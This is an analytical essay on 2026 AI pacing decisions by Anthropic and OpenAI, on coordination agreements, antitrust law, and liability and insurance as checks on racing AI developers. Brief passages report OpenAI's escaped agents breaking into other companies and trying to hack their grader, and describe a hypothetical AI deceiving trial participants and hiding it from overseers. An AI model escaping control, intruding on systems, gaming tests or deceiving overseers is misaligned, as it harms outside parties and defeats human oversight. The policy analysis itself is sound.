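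Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to delay any model that reached a certain level of capability before certain protections were in place. In a February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop in such a case regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and keeps it separate from the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. A voluntary policy can be stricter than the law, but the company can also rewrite it when it becomes burdensome.

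Both companies had therefore written the difficulty of slowing down alone into their policies before the alarming events of that summer.

### June to August 2026: alarm and a partial pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios. Its paper *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people directing each step, could make it harder for people to keep control.

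Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. In a passage quoted by Dawn, Anthropic said a pause by one company "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would mainly change which developer was ahead.

Some researchers doubted Anthropic's warning. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic pointed to AI writing more of its code as evidence, but another critic, Giansiracusa, thought this showed only that the technology was helpful.

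On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had broken into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. The financial damage was small, but Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training.

The employee petition followed that month. Its page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", which is milder than many summaries of their position because being under pressure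 not to slow is different from being unable to.

Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was slowing the release of new models as well as their development.

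OpenAI nevertheless launched GPT-6 Astra within about three weeks. A company can pause training and still sell a model it has already trained, and OpenAI did restrict Astra's strongest hacking abilities. But customers and competitors saw OpenAI release a major new model during what it called a slowdown.

Astra was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In the same week, Altman discussed with employees whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The shortage makes OpenAI's restraint harder to interpret, because processors that are not training the next model can serve paying customers.

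### September: the chief executives agree

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had considered earlier calls for a pause pointless because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

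The heads of three competitors supported him within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier appeals. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed to be worked out.

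Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He expected the new emphasis on safety to have downsides but thought it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to admit embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and it was the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own. The other two depended on other companies and governments. Musk's and Hassabis's short statements included no promises about their own companies.

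David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour or influence the election. Berkowitz also saw a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid restrictions it had no part in writing.

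### What the companies did next

Anthropic began working with the embedded evaluators during the autumn. On 19 November, it sold shares to the public and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced several further steps that the company was taking alone:

- Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model, known as pretraining, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety.
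- It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its existing models stayed on sale.
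- After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research on better ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this rule as experimental.

The 14-day wait is short, and researchers can keep using the previous model until it ends. If a new frontier model arrived every four months, they could still use the newest one for about 15 of every 17 weeks. Amodei called the rule a small first step.

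OpenAI continued to look for a joint arrangement. Altman presented employees with three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to slow AI down at all, and even harder to get every leading developer to agree on how.

### Did the companies act against their own interest?

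OpenAI interrupted its training in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic postponed its own that November, although no agreement required either to do so. These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which no company ever slows down unless its rivals do.

OpenAI's pause is the weaker evidence of sacrifice. Its agents had just attacked other companies, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits, new laws and a loss of customers. A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped to repair the system. The pause shows that an alarming event can change what a developer considers profitable, but not that the developer will give up profit to protect other people.

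Anthropic's delay is more informative because no particular incident or concern caused it, according to Amodei in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He considered the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay could use up nearly half of its lead.

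The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's rate of progress. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company lost six full weeks of progress and worked at the new speed for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make about 77% more progress than in a full year at the old speed. The actual loss is probably smaller, because some other work on capabilities continues during a pretraining delay.

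Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The market price was less than two weeks old, and investors were also reacting to the rest of the essay, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay made the company more valuable. But it is hard to reconcile with the common claim that any company's shares will fall if it slows down for safety.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to act. The announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety supporters, whom the company had once counted as its closest allies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Outsiders also can't tell whether the model would have been ready for training in November anyway.

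In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a good reputation is part of how one company can improve the others. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

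If Amodei is right, competition for talented employees gives companies a reason to adopt safety measures that customers would never notice. This incentive applies only to practices that job candidates know and care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that had little to do with their decision. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests, and sometimes doesn't.

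Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to stay at the frontier, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads. Staying there encourages the others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension, but Mowshowitz thinks the tradeoff is a bad one because he believes even the most careful company's standards are far too low.

### Or do they want someone to bind them?

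The companies' public statements fit another interpretation at least as well, which is that they would like everyone to slow down but none of them will slow down much alone. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would accomplish little, and Altman looked for rivals to join him. Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In November, he proposed a law that would apply to every leading developer.

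An honest company could make such requests, though Sacks treated them as a sign of bad faith. Neither firm in the earlier testing example will test alone, but each would sincerely welcome a rule that bound them both. A company that expected a rule to hurt its smaller competitors would ask for one in much the same words, so the request alone is weak evidence of a company's motives.

The steps companies take without a rule are better evidence, and so far these have been modest. Anthropic's delay is six weeks, with an option to extend. OpenAI's pause did not keep Astra off the market. A purely selfish company might also take small steps like these, because it would lose little by them. Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved larger changes, such as a lasting limit on the growth of capabilities, for an agreement or a law.

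This pattern suggests that both interpretations are partly right. Alarm has led companies to accept delays of several weeks on their own. But no company has yet shown that it would let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework strictly requires this.

Anthropic may soon provide a better test. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company's safety work is not good enough by January 2027. If a competitor releases a stronger model before then, a further delay would hurt Anthropic far more than the first six weeks did.

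## Can companies bind one another by agreement?

Companies that would slow down only alongside their rivals could sign a contract to do so. An agreement of this kind needs four parts:

- A shared standard: what each company must do, described exactly enough for an outsider to tell whether it has done it.
- A trigger: the event that brings the duty into force, and another that ends it.
- Detection: a way to find out when a company breaks its word.
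- A penalty: a loss that outweighs whatever a company gains by cheating.

Anthropic set similar conditions in its June 2026 paper on self-improving AI, writing that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

### How large must the penalty be?

In the earlier example of two firms that test AI systems before release, both would agree to nine months of testing, but each would gain by secretly testing less. The table shows how much a firm gains, in billions of dollars, if its rival keeps to the agreement.

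| Months the cheat really tests | Saved on testing and won from the rival | Added risk to the cheat | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| 3 | 46 | 15 | 31 |
| 0 | 69 | 35 | 34 |

The best way to cheat is to skip testing altogether. To deter that, the penalty must exceed $34 billion if the rival is certain to find out, or $68 billion if the chance of discovery is one half.

A small breach may need a larger penalty than a big one, because it is harder to notice. If a firm that skips all its tests has a 90% chance of discovery, a $38 billion penalty is enough to deter it. If a firm that stops three months early has only a 20% chance of discovery, deterring it takes a $90 billion penalty.

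Stricter standards also need larger penalties. Under an agreement to test for 21 months, the length that is best for society, a firm that skipped its tests would gain about $121 billion.

The rival could penalize cheating itself by ending the agreement. If both firms went back to no testing, each would be $46 billion worse off per release than under the agreement. If they expect to release one more pair of systems on the same terms, and care about that release as much as the current one, a chance of discovery above 74% is enough to deter cheating. But the threat is useless against a firm that expects the current release to decide the race. Unlike a fine, carrying out the threat would also raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 8%, so outsiders would suffer for one firm's cheating.

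### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues give a general condition for when a company gains by cooperating. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. The company gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone rushes, and d if both rush. Being careful is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

An agreement can help to bring about each of the five changes that favour cooperation:

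- High trust (a larger p): inspectors can show each company that the other is keeping its word.
- Shared upside (a larger a): companies can pool safety research, so being careful together costs less.
- Low exposure (a larger b): an exit clause can release a company as soon as its rival cheats.
- Low advantage (a smaller c): a fine can take away what a cheat would gain.
- Shared downside (a smaller d): companies can share evidence of danger, which may convince them that an open race would be worse than they thought.

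Who receives a fine also matters. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a is 3, b is 0, c is 4 and d is 1. Suppose a firm must pay 2 if it rushes while its rival is careful. If the money goes to charity, c falls to 2 and the game becomes a stag hunt, where each firm still has to trust the other. If the careful rival receives the money, b also rises to 2, and each firm then does better by being careful whatever the other does.

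Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is unclear, there is no sharp boundary between keeping it and breaking it. For example, a firm could keep a promise to test for nine months while using only two testers and very little computing power.

### A race with voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. In each round, a team either pays for precautions and moves one step, or skips them and moves s steps, where s is more than 1. Teams that finish together share the prize. A team that always skips precautions has a probability p_r of losing everything it has won.

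If the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. Unsafe teams earn the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r, so safety is better for the pair when s(1 − p_r) is below 1.
- A team that has no idea what its rival will do is better off being safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). This cutoff is higher because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one.

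If s is 1.5, the cutoffs are 33% and 78%. Between those cutoffs, teams tend to race even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

Han and colleagues then allow teams to promise each other to take precautions. The promise counts only if both teams make it. If one team breaks it, the other can slow the cheat down, though this usually slows its own progress too. A team that refuses to promise can rush without being punished. Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour would spread in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy the most successful.

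When the risk is low, most teams rush openly and refuse to promise to be safe. In the lower part of the range between the cutoffs, most teams make the promise, keep it and punish teams that break it. At higher risks, most teams are safe without promising anything.

Teams don't benefit from refusing to promise in the middle range because the teams that punish cheats are careful only with partners who make the same promise. They race against everyone else, so a team that refuses gains no lead over them. Punishment still has to be effective. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams promise and then cheat. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, but halving the punishment makes it less effective in the middle range.

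Han and colleagues also tested punishment without the option to refuse. If it was effective and took little from the punisher, it discouraged unsafe development even when the risk was low and they consider rushing desirable. They call this over-regulation and see the freedom to refuse as the remedy.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the winnings of the team that took the risk. With s at 1.5, open rushing counts as desirable in the model up to a 33% chance of disaster. People outside the race would hardly accept that risk if the disaster could reach them, so they would see the freedom to refuse as a gap in the agreement.

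The teams can also see immediately when a partner cheats, and can reliably slow that partner down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts. An AI company with a damaged reputation might lose some customers and recruits, but its research would not necessarily slow.

### Pausing after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed an agreement with a more specific trigger. As Felstead describes their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds agreed in advance.

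A shared pause gives companies less reason to hide a failure, because the one that reports it doesn't fall behind. It also stops rivals from speeding up when they hear the warning. But a company can still avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly, and its rivals can claim that their models aren't similar enough for the pause to apply. The scheme therefore needs a common set of tests and someone other than the developers to decide which models are similar enough.

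Alaga and Schuett consider several ways to put the scheme into practice. Each company could decide for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. The companies could sign a formal agreement with one another. Or each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also make conditional promises without signing anything. Anthropic's support in June 2026 for a pause that others would join is one example.

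A company risks little by making a promise like this, because the promise takes effect only if the others act. For the same reason, it may never take effect. If every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their promises and go on racing. To avoid this, they would still have to choose a common date or trigger.

An appeal to everyone at once doesn't solve this either. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Some may also not have wanted to pause. Amodei, for example, considered a pause at that time pointless.

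An unconditional promise can sometimes achieve more. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company needed a contract for this. But evaluators slow a company down much less than a pause would. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned that the companies would control such audits until they made firm, public commitments.

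In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close runner-up forces the leader to take risks, so withdrawing at that point could greatly reduce the danger. The leader also wouldn't have to trust a rival's safety work.

But the promise is weak. OpenAI itself decides whether another project is safety-conscious enough and how close it is to AGI, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. A company that has spent billions of dollars on its own models and believes it is more careful than its rivals can easily conclude that none of them qualifies.

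### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves. US chemical companies that join the Responsible Care programme promise to follow common rules on health, safety and the environment. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared chemical companies' toxic releases, as reported to the government, and found that members had improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit sanctions at the time, so a company could join for the sake of its reputation and change very little.

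US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects power plants and spreads good practices among them. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care. They suggest that sanctions may explain the difference, because INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and punish operators.

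This comparison supports the case for sanctions but cannot show how much difference they made. All US nuclear operators belong to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The industries also differ in other ways. When INPO began, most US electricity companies had local monopolies, so they did not lose customers to more reckless operators. They also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. AI companies may share that risk, but they compete for the same customers.

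An agreement without sanctions can even protect companies from having to do more than the minimum. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise agree not to compete on testing, since each would save money if none did more than the agreed minimum.

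### Why a pause may be illegal

The diesel case fell under antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group, because sellers that jointly produce less can charge more.

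Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court could therefore treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without asking whether it made anyone safer.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, whose risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who don't buy it. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses,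 and state governments can sue even if federal agencies don't.

The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make an agreement work also make it easier to attack in court, because each is evidence that competitors have agreed to restrict supply. The table compares the main options, following Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | What holds a company to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
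| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops the others |
| A contract between the companies | Its contract with its rivals | High |
| A law that orders all of them to stop | The state | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety in ways that don't delay products. Miller, a lawyer, argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a federal case but would not stop customers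 or states from suing.

### Should AI companies get an exemption?

In September 2026, Amodei called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

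The testing example supports an exemption. An agreement to test for nine months leaves both firms better off than no testing and lowers society's average loss by about $3.5 trillion. A law that forbids such an agreement protects competition but leaves the public worse off.

Critics reply that companies would use the exemption to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that an antitrust waiver would let a handful of powerful companies from one country set the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,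 Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

Some of these critics fear that the leaders will shut out newcomers, and others that they will exploit their customers. An agreement that slowed only the leaders would give smaller companies time to catch up. It would shut them out only if the leaders also obtained rules that were expensive to follow, and Ferguson worried about that combination. Customers could lose out even without such rules, because four companies that agreed to postpone their next models could save billions of dollars on training and keep charging for the old ones.

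An exemption could include conditions that would make it less useful to a cartel. Companies might have to publish the terms, keep prices out of their discussions, spend what they save on safety work, and let an outsider decide when the slowdown ends. Felstead, who opposes a general exemption, supports a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition. Another argued that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that if they considered safety, they would have to consider many other goals too. A third preferred direct regulation of AI. The Chamber is a business lobby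 and did not name the experts, so their answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

### Where the authorities stand

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. However, US authorities have not ruled out cooperation entirely. In 2026 the Department of Justice and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and commenters asked them in several submissions to protect joint work on AI safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

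The European Union's top antitrust enforcer took the view that competition between AI companies reduces risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate them. In most of the race models, competition increases risk, although the models leave out some of its benefits, such as customers being able to leave a careless supplier. EU law forbids agreements that limit production or technical development, but exempts some that bring wider benefits and give consumers a fair share of them. A safety agreement might qualify, but the companies would have to show that the restriction was necessary.

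*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US and European regulators were investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry. The regulators are unlikely to welcome an agreement between the largest companies while those investigations continue.

Companies can be sued for coordinating even without a written contract. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown within ten days of their chief executives' public statements in favour of pacing. The suit portrays their public agreement as a pact to shortchange paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). If a court accepted that argument, companies would have reason to avoid even endorsing one another's safety proposals. If the court rejected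 it because the companies had not bound one another to anything, they could keep making such statements, but a contract with penalties would be as risky as before.

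## Can liability, insurance and taxes make unsafe settings unprofitable?

Companies will agree to protect outsiders only as far as doing so serves their own interests. A government can change those interests by making each developer pay for the harm it causes others, which economists call internalising an externality. It can tax the developer for the risk in advance or make it liable for compensating victims afterwards. Compulsory insurance combines the two, because the developer pays a premium in advance and the insurer compensates the victims.

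In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that liability suits AI better than a tax does. A tax works well for climate change because we can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide but can't trace a particular flood to one emitter. With AI, we can't easily estimate how much risk a developer's decision adds, but we can often trace an accident to the system that caused it.

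### What full payment would achieve

In the earlier testing example, two racing firms don't test at all. If each had to bear the full $50 trillion that a disaster costs society, it would test for 18 months, which is still less than the 21 months that would be best for society. The gap remains because liability corrects for harm to outsiders but not for the rivalry between the firms. Every three months of testing costs a racing firm $23 billion, of which $15 billion is business lost to its rival. The firm counts that $15 billion as a cost, although society loses nothing when customers switch suppliers.

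A larger problem is that no court can collect $50 trillion from a firm worth $1 trillion. The disaster in the example would also destroy the firm, leaving nothing to collect. A law that made the firms liable for all the harm would therefore change nothing. The first three months of testing would still cost each firm $23 billion and be worth only $20 billion to it, so neither firm would test.

Liability does work for an accident that the firm can afford. Suppose the same systems could also cause an accident that costs outsiders $200 billion. Without testing, the chance of this accident is 20%, and every three months of testing halves it. The accident gives the firms an extra reason to test only if they are liable for it. In that case, the first three months of testing save each firm another $20 billion, or $40 billion in total, so both firms test for three months. This also cuts the chance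 of the $50 trillion disaster from 8% to 4%, even though nobody could make the firms pay for that disaster.

### Developers who cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant without enough money to pay "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party that can lose only what it owns treats every larger loss as if it were that size. It therefore takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since the policy would mostly cover losses it could never have paid. Weil applies the same reasoning to AI in Noema. If a system might kill a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll could be higher.

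The problem also depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Shavell found that a negligence rule can give judgment-proof parties a stronger incentive to be careful, because a careful party keeps everything it owns.

To see why, suppose that a firm without a rival is worth $1 trillion and could cause an accident that costs outsiders $5 trillion but leaves its own business intact. The chance of the accident is 4%. Testing works as before and costs $8 billion for three months. Society would want 12 months of testing.

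- Under strict liability, the firm tests for 6 months. It spends $16 billion and still has a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, which makes $26 billion in total.
- Under a negligence rule that requires 9 months, the firm tests for 9 months. This costs $24 billion and frees it from liability.
- Under a negligence rule that requires 12 months, the firm ignores the rule. Complying would cost $32 billion, so it prefers to test for 6 months and risk bankruptcy.

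Weil nevertheless prefers strict liability. Many people already accept it for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* puts frontier AI development in the same group. A negligence rule requires a court to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe. It also gives a developer no reason to look for precautions better than the accepted ones. These arguments are good when the developer can pay for the accident. For larger accidents, a negligence rule may achieve more if the court can set a sensible standard. Neither rule helps if the disaster itself would destroy the developer, because even a firm that escaped liability by being careful would have nothing left.

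### Paying for near misses

Weil's main remedy is to collect damages before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer would pay each participant another $20 million to cover that risk.

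OpenAI's escaped agents would be a test case. They did little financial damage when they broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, so ordinary compensation would be small. Under Weil's proposal, a jury would also have to consider how much damage agents like these could have done.

American courts would have trouble accepting such awards. They usually require malice or recklessness before they grant punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that legislators could change the requirement of malice or recklessness and that some precedents support high multiples. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the change would affect all of tort law and that such awards would be too erratic for developers to learn how much care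 to take.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil points out that regulators must do the same, and that a jury would know more because it would have seen how the system failed.

A harder problem is that an award of $2 billion makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if a near miss is certain. If one in ten such systems causes a near miss, the award would have to be $20 billion, or 2,000 times the compensation. The award can also exceed what the developer owns. An untested system in the earlier example has a 4% chance of costing outsiders $49 trillion, so the damages for a near miss would be $1.96 trillion, nearly twice what the firm is worth.

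A catastrophe may also happen without a near miss first. Weil acknowledges that developers who are confident of avoiding small accidents may take too much risk of a large one. Worse, the threat of punitive damages could lead them to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this objection and proposes basing punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers would pay most for the kinds of accident whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

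### Compulsory insurance

The law could also require a developer to have insurance before it releases a system. Weil would require more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't release a system if no insurer would sell it a policy and no investors would provide the money instead.

The next table applies this to the two racing firms, on the assumption that the insurer can see how long a firm tests and charges a premium equal to the average payout.

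| Cover required from each firm | Months each firm tests | Chance of disaster | Premium for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8% | None |
| $200 billion | 3 | 4% | $4 billion |
| $2 trillion | 6 | 2% | $20 billion |
| $4 trillion | 9 | 1% | $20 billion |
| $49 trillion | 18 | 0.13% | $31 billion |

The cover can be useful even if it is smaller than the harm. Anything above $150 billion is enough to make the first three months of testing worthwhile. But even that is far more than the American scheme for nuclear accidents provides, which is about $16 billion.

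In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance would also counter what Trout calls the winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to go ahead. An insurer with its own estimate of the danger could refuse to cover that developer or charge it more.

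These benefits depend on insurers being able to judge the risk. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. An insurer that underestimates the risk encourages the release of a dangerous system. Insurers can be judgment-proof too, so one might be tempted to sell cheap cover against a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. A law would therefore have to require insurers to hold enough capital to pay.

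*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. But if an insurer covers AI accidents without including their risk in the premium, a developer gains nothing by making them less likely.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must buy insurance up to a limit, and they owe nothing for damage above that limit, which the public bears.

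Trout wants a similar arrangement for accidents that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would be exclusive, so they would claim only from the developer, not its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, which makes the risk easier to insure.

Weil thinks nuclear insurance is the wrong model for AI. It mainly has to compensate victims, because regulators already know how to make a nuclear plant safe. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers need a reason to worry about the worst outcomes, and a limit on liability takes that reason away.

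Whether this objection holds depends on where the limit is. A limit of $10 billion would make a developer worth $1 trillion much less careful. A limit above the total that the developer and its insurers could pay would make no difference, because nobody could collect more than that total.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the losses private insurers can't, and charge each developer according to its risk. Governments already support insurance against terrorism. The paper argues that this would cause fewer lawsuits than Weil's punitive damages and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce. It notes that governments couldn't pay out after human extinction either, but the premium would still deter developers because it is due before the disaster. In the example, a premium based on the full external harm would be $1.96 trillion for an untested system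 and about $31 billion after 18 months of testing.

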